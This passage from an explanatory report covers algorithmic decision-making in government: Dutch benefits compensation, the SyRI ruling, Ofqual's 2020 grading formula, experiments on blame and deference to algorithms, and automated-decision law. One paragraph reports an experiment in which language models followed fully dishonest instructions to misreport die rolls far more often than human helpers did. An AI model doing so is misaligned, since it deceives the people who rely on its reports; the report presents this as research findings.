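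Compensation has taken much longer than the resignation. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the memo, is now the minister responsible for it. About 69,000 people applied, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Each receives at least 30,000 euros, and the average is just over 40,000. By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had also claimed for further losses, such as a house or a job, and 3,300 of them had received compensation. The foundation handling most of these claims was completing about 300 a month in September but needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

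The whole operation had cost about 6.9 billion euros by the end of 2025, according to answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people who had worked closely on the assessments said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Internal documents showed that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings about this. If the figure is right, nearly half of the recognised victims did not qualify, and their cases delayed help for those who did. The ministry is not asking parents to repay compensation they received wrongly.

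Some children of victims want their own compensation. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Three members of parliament raised the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). The court treated the family as exceptional, with more than 200,000 euros reclaimed, offset or withheld over eight benefit years, so other children will not automatically win.

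### The SyRI judgment

While the benefits office was using its model unnoticed, campaigners were challenging another Dutch system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), in court. SyRI searched for fraud across several kinds of benefit and tax. Its regulations let public bodies combine seventeen categories of data, including people's work, taxes, property, debts, fines, education, housing and benefits. A central office replaced names with codes, compared the combined files with a risk model, and identified the people who matched so that agencies could investigate them. Officials at the social affairs ministry devised SyRI in 2014, and four local authorities used it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

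Five organisations and two individuals brought the case. The organisations included a committee of human rights lawyers, two privacy groups and a national council representing benefit claimants. The country's largest trade union federation joined them. Jacobson (2020) reported in *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules* that they objected to the government using SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, sent the judges a brief supporting the challenge.

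On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). Article 8 allows a government to intrude on privacy for a good reason if the intrusion is proportionate. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason and that the state could use new technology to do it. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. The judges therefore could not check the government's description of what SyRI did, or rule out that it was singling out poor people and migrants. People flagged by SyRI were not told, so they could not defend themselves.

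Secrecy hurt the government's case in The Hague because Article 8 required the state to justify the intrusion. In Clifford Johnson's earlier case against launch on warning, secrecy had hurt the challenger instead. The government did not appeal the Hague ruling.

The claimants could sue because parliament had passed a law about SyRI and the regulations listed its data. The benefits office had adopted its risk model without any comparable law, so nobody had an obvious text to challenge. The ruling may have stopped the less harmful of the two systems, though it could not have fixed the strict recovery rule in any case.

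### Grades without exams

Six weeks after the SyRI ruling, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. Students applying to university normally take A-levels at 18, graded from A* down to E, and can lose their place if they miss a required grade. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had to provide grades without exams. It aimed to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam, according to its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Ofqual also told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that it wanted the grades to carry the same "currency" as those of other years.

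Teachers gave each student a grade in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. In most classes Ofqual used only the ranking, because it expected teachers to be better at ordering their own students than at comparing them with students at other schools. It also had reason to doubt the grades, since teachers had awarded an A or A* to about 38 percent of A-level entries, compared with about 25 percent in 2019. Grades can come out too high even when teachers are honest. If three students each have a two-in-three chance of a B, a teacher will reasonably predict a B for all three, although one of them would probably have done worse in the exam. A formula that matches the usual results has to give one of them a lower grade.

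Ofqual called its method the direct centre-level performance approach, a "centre" being a school or college. For each grade, the share of the class who should receive it was

*C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *C* is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade in the subject, usually over three years. The other terms adjust for changes in the students' ability. *q* is the share of this year's class who would get the grade if they did as well as students across the country with similar results in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. *p* is the same forecast for the school's past students. *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

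Take a chemistry class of twenty at an invented school with weak results, where Ofqual has everybody's GCSE results, so that *r* is 1:

| | A* | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School's past results (*C*) | 0% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Forecast for this year's class (*q*) | 4% | 14% | 26% | 30% | 17% | 9% |
| Forecast for past students (*p*) | 3% | 10% | 22% | 30% | 22% | 13% |
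| Predicted share, *C* + *q* − *p* | 1% | 9% | 24% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Students out of twenty | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Students then receive grades in order of rank. Hannah Price is the best chemist the school has had in years, and her teachers gave her an A*. But one student is 5 percent of the class, and the formula predicts that only 1 percent will get an A*, so she gets an A. This example leaves out a final national adjustment. Her own GCSE results make up only a twentieth of the class forecast. The school's past students also did worse than their GCSEs had predicted, and the formula applies the same shortfall to this year's students, including Hannah. Two students at the bottom of the ranking must get an E, even if their teachers expected them to do better.

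This is a reasonable forecast for the whole class, but for Hannah it is a poor substitute for an exam. An exam is one of the few chances a student at a weak school has to prove that she is better than its record. Before the results came out, someone warned in an email that students would "be judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". The email was released under freedom of information law and reported by John Dickens in *Schools Week* (2021).

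The formula could not work for very small classes, because the results of a few past students are a poor guide to the next student's grade. Where a school had about five entries or fewer in a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' grades. For about five to fifteen entries it combined the teachers' grades with the formula, and above that it disregarded the teachers' grades. This was statistically sensible, but small classes are more common in private schools, so those schools benefited more from teachers' generous grading. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 at comprehensives, the ordinary state schools.

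### The "mutant algorithm"

Students received their grades on 13 August 2020. Ofqual had lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2 percent. National results were slightly better than in 2019, but that did not help a student who had lost a place at medical school. Students could not appeal themselves. Their schools could, but they had to show grounds such as an error in the data or a past record that was not a fair guide to the 2020 class.

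Students protested outside the Department for Education and in Parliament Square, some chanting obscenities about the algorithm, and several prepared to go to court. Scotland had abandoned a similar adjustment on 11 August, and England did the same on 17 August, four days after the results. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students would now receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

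On 26 August Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades had almost been derailed by a "mutant algorithm". He had called the results "robust" and "dependable" on the day they came out. The algorithm had done roughly what the government asked for. On 31 March Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had formally directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual was legally obliged to have regard to the direction. Since teachers' grades were far higher than those of previous years, following it would have meant lowering a great many of them, with or without a computer.

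Williamson's instruction still left Ofqual with choices. He did not tell it to ignore teachers' grades in large classes or to allow individual students almost no appeal. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chairman, told a parliamentary committee in September that the regulator had first recommended holding exams with students spaced apart, and that the minister had decided to cancel them. He also admitted that it was a fundamental mistake to think the public would ever accept the calculated grades. The head of Ofqual stepped down the day before Johnson's remark and the department's most senior civil servant lost his job the next day, while Williamson stayed in office for another year.

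Johnson's phrase is one of the clearest recorded examples of a leader blaming an algorithm for a policy, but it doesn't show that the government adopted the algorithm to have something to blame. Williamson gave a good public reason for using it. If grades suddenly become more generous, employers and universities can no longer compare applicants from different years, and students with strict teachers lose out to students with lenient ones. The reversal had these effects. Teachers' judgement also determined grades in 2021, when nearly 45 percent were A or A*, and results didn't return close to their old level until 2023.

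### A hidden model and a published one

Johnson's attempt to blame the algorithm was easy to check because both the instruction and the formula were public by then. Ofqual had described its general approach in the spring and published the precise details with the results, in a report of more than 300 pages. It had held the details back until then, apparently because schools could have used them to work out grades early. Within hours of the report's release, statisticians and journalists were explaining why small classes had done better. Parents could argue about a published rule instead of wondering what their child had done wrong.

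Dutch parents had no such rule to read, and the officials who checked them did not know why the model had picked them either. Members of parliament asked to see the model in October 2021, nearly two years after the benefits office had last used it. The ministry replied that software could not easily be turned into readable documents, and sent more than seventy related documents instead. Because of this secrecy, each family's trouble looked like its own, and Ms Duarte could not have known that thousands of other single parents were also searching for old receipts.

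Publication only partly explains why England reversed its decision so quickly. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with the grades their teachers had given them. Many of their parents were voters whom ministers did not want to offend, and nobody suspected the students of anything. A Dutch mother whom the state treated as a fraudster had much less reason to expect sympathy, and might not even have told her neighbours.

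## Experiments on blame and deference, 2018 to 2026

Like Boris Johnson, leaders at Stanford Medical Center blamed an algorithm in 2020, after only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors received covid vaccines, although some administrators and remote workers had made the list. Joo's *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* recounts that the leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms", and that protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Some of the anger was evidently directed at the algorithm, but we can't tell from a protest how much of it would otherwise have been directed at the leaders.

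In some experiments, researchers describe the same bad outcome to randomly chosen groups of people, change only who or what made the decision, and compare how much blame each group assigns. Other studies examine whether decision-makers use machines to feel or look less responsible, and whether they follow a machine's advice when they should not.

### Blame for a machine's mistake

Feier and colleagues used real money. In 2019 they asked 149 people at a German university to solve ten picture puzzles each. One puzzle, picked at random, then determined whether another participant received a bonus. Before the draw, each solver could either rely on her own answers or delegate. About half could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the solver's pay by up to 40 tokens,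 worth 10 cents each, and had to choose an amount in advance for every possible case. These were the average changes in the solver's pay, in tokens:

| | Solver could delegate to a person | Solver could delegate to an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's own answer was right | +20.28 | +23.78 |
| Delegate's answer was right | +20.94 | +27.00 |
| Solver's own answer was wrong | +7.29 | +8.53 |
| Delegate's answer was wrong | +8.26 | +12.96 |

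People gave a small reward on average even after a mistake, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. When the answer was wrong, a solver who had used the algorithm got 4.43 tokens more than one who had relied on herself. A gap this large would arise by chance alone only about 4% of the time. A solver who had delegated to a person got 0.97 tokens more than one who had relied on herself, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

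Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. But they tested the two groups separately and did not report a test comparing them. The gains from delegating differ by 3.46 tokens between the groups, with a margin of error of about 5 tokens either way, according to a rough calculation from the published results. The experiment therefore does not establish whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment more than delegating to a person does. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports that two of the three researchers on Feier's team had found in 2018 that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person.

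In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested the concern that judges can use risk scores to avoid blame. They asked 2,765 Americans, in two samples, to read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, he receives advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of prison. Participants rated how much they blamed him on a scale from 1 to 10.

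Blame on the judge rose slightly both when he followed the algorithm, by 9 percent of the scale, and when he rejected it, by 6 percent. The researchers had predicted that following it would reduce his blame and that rejecting it would increase it. People did blame the algorithm when it recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm, and neither changed how willing people were to vote for the judge. In a third sample, of 1,423 people, the effects pointed the same way but were too small to distinguish from chance. It is therefore safer to conclude that the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame than that it increased his blame.

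Answers from the third sample suggest a reason. People who thought the judge should have relied more on his own judgement blamed him more for following the algorithm, and one of them said that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is fragile. They also found that when the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed him about a third more than people with the least. A judge whose critics mostly have high trust in experts therefore has some reason to follow the algorithm, even if the public as a whole gives him none.

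Using an algorithm seems to protect public bodies from blame no more than it protects judges. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by a public organisation. Respondents held the organisation just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when a person had, but held it more responsible for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one developed externally. This gives an agency a private reason to buy its software from a contractor, as Indiana did, although the state had public reasons too. The result may not hold in other countries, because the childcare benefits affair may have made the Dutch unusually unforgiving of this kind of failure.

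The German experiment and the two surveys differ in several ways that could explain their results. The German students' choices moved real money, while survey respondents only gave ratings, which had no consequences for the person being judged. The harm in the German experiment was a lost bonus, not a death or discrimination. The students had no official duty to solve the puzzles themselves, whereas a judge has a duty to decide cases. The students also handed over the whole task, while the judge kept the final decision. No study has varied these features one at a time. The surveys are closer to government in their subject, and they give little support to the idea that citizens forgive an official because he used a machine. But they measure strangers' opinions about a short story. A real official may care more about whether an inquiry can trace the decision to him, which rating scales don't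 measure.

People may also blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. Joo asked 180 people to divide responsibility for five kinds of incident, such as an AI labelling Black people in photographs as gorillas, among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated the AI's mental capacities, such as planning and feeling, from 1 to 7. For each additional point on that scale, they gave the AI about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 points less. The shares had to add up to 100, so any increase for the AI had to come from another party. A follow-up experiment avoided this problem by letting people rate each party separately. It gave one version of the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film, and Joo reports that seeing a mind in an AI did make people readier to blame it. If that holds for government services, an agency could shift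 blame more easily to a chatbot with a friendly name than to the spreadsheet that set care budgets in Idaho.

### Reasons for handing a decision over

Officials might still automate to protect themselves if they wrongly expect people to blame the machine, or if they want to feel less guilty. Feier and colleagues found no sign that solvers planned to use the machine to avoid blame. About 56 percent delegated to the algorithm and 46 percent to the person, a difference that could be due to chance. The people most likely to delegate were those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a respectable reason to delegate.

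Hüholt and Szech tested the motive with a harder choice, in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Each participant could keep a 5-dollar donation for a mosquito net, which would protect one child, or switch to a 7-dollar donation for vitamin A, which would help seven. Both charities reduce small children's risk of dying. Participants could also let another participant's choice or an AI decide, but then they would never learn the result. The researchers paid out one donation in ten, except in a version of the second experiment where the choice was hypothetical.

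| | Delegated when offered a person | Delegated when offered an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, real donations | 6.8% | 17.0% |
| German and US adults, real donations | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| German and US adults, hypothetical donations | 20.7% | 25.9% |

In every version, more people delegated to the AI than to the person. When the donation was real rather than imaginary, more people delegated to the AI and fewer to the person. Hüholt and Szech take this as evidence that people use an AI to shed responsibility, since real decisions are more of a burden than imaginary ones. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, particularly if they had delegated to the AI.

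The reasons people gave in the first experiment complicate this explanation. Of roughly 400 people who could delegate to a person, 27 did, and 12 of them said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the roughly 400 who could delegate to an AI, 68 did, and 13 of them gave that reason. The big difference was in how many said the delegate would make a better decision, with 30 people saying this of the AI and only one saying it of the person.

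Hüholt and Szech argue that believing the AI would decide better was itself an excuse. In their second experiment, people who could delegate to an AI rated its ability at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Since the researchers assigned people to these versions at random, differences in prior opinion cannot explain this. However, the shift is small, and people might also have assumed that researchers would not entrust real donations to a bad program. The AI was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, though some people expected it to be wiser than they were.

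Nobody in these experiments could be criticised for the donation, so the responsibility people wanted to shed was mostly in their own minds. The same is true of a game in Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*. Each participant had 10 dollars to divide with a stranger and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, which took much longer. About 35 percent did so anyway, and they gave the stranger significantly less. A comparison group had an ordinary program that followed the same steps. Generous people were more likely to use ChatGPT than selfish people, presumably because keeping the money bothered them more. A conscientious official may likewise have more use for such an excuse than one with fewer scruples.

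Vague instructions can also make it easier for people to cheat. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published a series of experiments in *Nature* in which people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than a fifth were fully honest. Most people apparently found it easier to ask for profit than to write down a lie. In versions with language models, people did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human helpers to, but the machines followed fully dishonest instructions much more often. A government minister who asks officials for savings without asking how they will find them gives a similar instruction, and officials in Australia carried one out without a language model.

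Blame from a boss seems to work differently. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch recruited 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast sales of walking frames. Each manager received a forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI and could correct it before submitting it. The forecast was deliberately poor, so a manager who wanted to be accurate would correct it. Managers whose forecasts were off by more than 10 percent had to write a justification to the board, but some were told they would be excused from this if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

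With the human expert, this excuse reduced the average correction from 5.05 to 2.76 percent of the forecast. Because someone else would answer for the forecast, managers accepted a number they could have improved. With the AI, the average correction was 5.18 percent without the excuse and 5.99 percent with it, so managers did not use the excuse even though the rules gave them the same protection. However, managers who felt comfortable dealing with an AI socially corrected its forecast less than the others did. The groups were small, one with only 23 people, and the difference between the expert and AI results fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The penalty was also mild, since it required writing as few as 200 characters.

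Taken at face value, these results suggest that shifting responsibility to a machine eases people's consciences but does little to satisfy their superiors, who may not accept that a program can be at fault. That would fit the end of Robodebt, when the people in charge blamed each other more than the computer. But the participants were students, members of the public and business managers, and few of them are likely to have faced anything like a royal commission.

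### Recommendations to judges

Bail decisions in Kentucky provide evidence from officials at work. A Kentucky judge typically sets bail within a day of an arrest, after a few minutes on the telephone with a court officer. In the spring of 2011, the officer could already tell the judge whether a points table rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June, a new law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Because the points stayed the same, researchers can separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

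Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50 percent relative to those for high-risk defendants. For defendants just below the high-risk line, where the two groups are most alike, the rise was about 40 percent. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously ignored in about one decision in five, so part of the rise might have come from new information. Allowing for that, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 percent rise in cases just below the line to the recommendation itself. Ozer and colleagues quote a figure of about 50 percent from an earlier version of her paper.

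Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly to the judge. In her model a judge sets money bail when

*m* × *B* > *d* × *C*

Here *m* is the chance that the defendant will commit a new offence or miss court if released without money bail, and *B* is the blame the judge would then face. *d* is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *C* is the judge's loss from jailing someone. For an invented defendant with *m* at 20 percent and *d* at 50 percent, if *B* is 10 and *C* is 3, the judge's expected loss is 2.0 from leniency and 1.5 from money bail, so he requires money bail. If the recommendation lets him share the blame with the legislature and *B* drops to 7, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1.4, and he releases the defendant without money bail even though his estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

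The model fits the data, but Albright did not measure blame. Judges may have been following the legislature's stated wishes. They may also have wanted to avoid the effort of giving a reason, which was required when they departed from the recommendation, though "flight risk" was enough. Albright supports her account with anecdotes, such as a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail had not matched the man's risk assessment. Her account is also compatible with the survey results of Ozer and colleagues, because judges can act on a fear of blame that the public would not assign.

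Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards returned to their usual decisions. The defendants had not become more dangerous, and the extra detentions made little difference to how many people missed court or reoffended. This is good evidence that judges respond to public scrutiny, but weaker evidence that they use the algorithm to deflect blame, since a judge who wants to look tough before an election has a reason to detain high-risk defendants whether or not a program recommends it.

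Two other studies that Albright cites suggest that recommendations matter outside bail hearings. David Hausman found that release rates fell by half when US immigration authorities stopped their risk tool from recommending release. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so he could not separate the two causes. Shawn Bushway and colleagues studied cases in which somebody had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Judges passed longer sentences when the figure was too high and shorter ones when it was too low. This comes closer to a test of undue deference than the Kentucky study does, because the recommendation was wrong by the guidelines' own rules.

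In Kentucky, by contrast, following the recommendation may have been right. The legislature had set the line between moderate and high risk at 14 points out of 24. It would have had to recommend leniency only below 4 points to match what judges were already doing. The recommendation was therefore a policy of releasing far more people, expressed through a score, and judges only partly followed it. About 90 percent of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but only 32 percent of all defendants had received lenient bail before the law. Even after that share rose by half, judges must still have been requiring money from roughly half of the defendants the state advised them to release without it.

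That resistance helps to explain why a 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society, a progressive legal organisation, gave a less favourable account of the same reform. The brief reported that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were locked up, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. The two findings about Kentucky measure different things. Judges can release more defendants without requiring bail money but not greatly reduce the number of people in jail, because defendants who would have paid would have gone home anyway.

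Frequent disagreement with an algorithm does not prove good judgement either. In the earlier study of bail overrides by Angelova and colleagues, most judges did no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to reject. The recommendations did influence them, since release rates dropped sharply at the score where the advice changed from release to detention. A judge can therefore give the score too much weight in one case and too little in the next, so it is hard to describe judges in general as either deferential or independent.

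### Automation bias and selective adherence

Following an algorithm's advice counts as automation bias only when there is other evidence that the advice is wrong. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who also worked on the Dutch survey about discrimination, tested for this bias. They gave people in the Netherlands a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about those teachers, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias should have made people stick to the algorithm's prediction more than the expert's. They did not do so in the first experiment, with 605 participants, or in the second, with 904.

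This shows only that people trusted an algorithm no more than an expert in the same position, not that they handled the contradiction well. Similarly, Ozer and colleagues found that the source of a judge's advice made no difference to how much he was blamed. Such a comparison would also miss harm that comes from scale, since one faulty program, unlike one mistaken expert, can advise every official in the country.

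Interviews with officials point the same way. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, asked officials who deal directly with the public how they used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, a smaller group ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. But people can misjudge their own habits, and officials have an obvious reason not to tell an interviewer that they do whatever the computer recommends. The tools were also of an older kind. None of the studies of officials described here involved a language model, which can give a fluent reason for each recommendation, and the experiments that did use language models were not about officials.

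In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it appeared whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. It is a problem for anyone who relies on officials to correct a biased system, as laws that require human review often do. If a program wrongly flags equal numbers of Dutch and Turkish applicants, and officials correct six in ten of the mistakes about the Dutch but only three in ten of those about the Turks, the Turkish applicants are left with nearly twice as many mistakes after the human check.

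The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, had a different result. Like the earlier participants, the civil servants showed no automation bias, but they showed no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, and encouraging if true, because it would mean that officials can learn from another department's wrongdoing. But the researchers had no sample of civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. The government had just resigned over its treatment of foreign parents, so the officials may also have guessed what an experiment about minority teachers was testing and been more careful in their answers than in their decisions at work.

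## Legal duties to keep a person in the decision, 1978 to 2026

Laws that require a person to take part in a decision are decades older than the experiments on how well people perform that role. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French plan to link the government's files on every citizen through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978. Under its second article, a court could not base a decision that involved judging someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Administrators and companies making such decisions could use a profile, but not as the only basis.

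The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended the weaker half of this rule to other countries. It gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. In 1992 the European Commission had explained that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". But the directive applied only where no person made the decision, so it did not cover an official who deferred to the computer.

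Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, kept the word "solely". Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces the text that Britain inherited, which covers decisions with legal or "similarly significant" effects and has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to governments because they can write the law themselves. Since 2017, Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where legislation permits them and an official would have no discretion. Under that rule an agency could automate a speeding fine but not Mrs Dale's housing claim, because Parliament's exception for misleading income requires judgement. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the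 agency's control.

### When a score counts as a decision

An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the computer proposed. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidance finalised in 2018, under which a reviewer counts only if he has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. An official who can correct a mistyped digit in Mrs Dale's claim but cannot disregard her back pay would fail that test.

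The EU Court of Justice widened the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the bank made the decision. But the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, so the applicant had nobody to ask for an explanation. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

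The court did not say how often someone must follow a score before he draws strongly on it. Kentucky's bail judges probably did not draw strongly on the recommendations they received, since they often rejected them. A housing official who refuses 97 of every 100 claims marked "high risk" probably does, even if he reads each file. In February 2025 the same court ruled on a second case, in which an Austrian had been refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Eric Loomis had no comparable right to learn how COMPAS had scored him.

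A rule that only people can make decisions may also work against the citizen. In 2018 Australia's Federal Court heard the case of a taxpayer who had received a computer-generated letter from the tax office that offered to settle his debt for a lump sum. He paid, and the office then demanded interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one, so it did not bind the tax office.

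### Britain's new safeguards and the duty to inquire

Britain has moved away from the European rule. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026. They allow most solely automated decisions but keep strict limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, lists the safeguards in Article 22C, which include rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

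These rights apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision (*Data protection and privacy*, part of the Act). Mrs Dale can demand that a person look at her letter if the housing program refuses her overnight, but she cannot use Article 22C if an official refuses her after weighing her score of 65, even though the score may have settled the matter. While the bill was before Parliament, Delli Santi (2025) argued in *Briefing*, written for the campaigning Open Rights Group, that the rights should also cover partly automated decisions, but the Act left those decisions out.

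Much therefore depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, the ICO wants to define "decision" broadly, which could bring British practice closer to the SCHUFA ruling. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

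Huq argues that public authorities' older duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding can help people whom Article 22C leaves out. The duty dates from a 1976 dispute in Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils. The education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools, because he doubted that it could select pupils in time when teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers, and so lacked the information he needed to call its decision unreasonable. Huq thinks that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability, as well as the facts of the case.

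A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on facial recognition supports Huq. The court found that South Wales Police had never properly checked whether its software was biased by race or sex, and rejected the manufacturer's commercial secrecy as an excuse. But the ruling relied on equality law, which imposes a specific duty. Under the Tameside principle, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. Paul Craig, an administrative lawyer whom Huq discusses, questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq replies that the information needed for a rational decision already depends on how much the authority relies on the system.

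His reasoning is sound within its limits, but for someone in Mrs Dale's position, the principle would be a poor substitute for Article 22C. She would have to learn that a program had scored her, find a lawyer, start proceedings within three months and show that the agency's ignorance was irrational. The principle could be useful to a whole class of claimants represented by a charity's lawyers.

### Rules that follow the effect of the system

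Other governments consider how a system's output affects people as well as whether an official was involved. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies some uses as high-risk, including deciding eligibility for essential public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop them. Agencies must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as one that only tidies up documents.

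These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) had already described a general softening of AI rules in the United States, Europe and China as governments put innovation ahead of precaution. Even when the Act applies in full, its definition of AI will exclude software that simply carries out rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered the calculation at the centre of Robodebt.

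Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making, in force since 2019, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. An agency answers a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, according to how serious and lasting the effects of its decisions could be. A computer may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

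In March 2024, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on AI that affects people's rights or safety. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites its requirements for notice, human consideration and remedies. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with one on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the people who oversee them and offer an appeal, but officials can grant waivers. The new memorandum no longer requires agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable.

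Suppose that the official keeps his override, weighs Mrs Dale's score and refuses her. The rules would treat her very differently from place to place:

| Rules | What she could expect |
|---|---|
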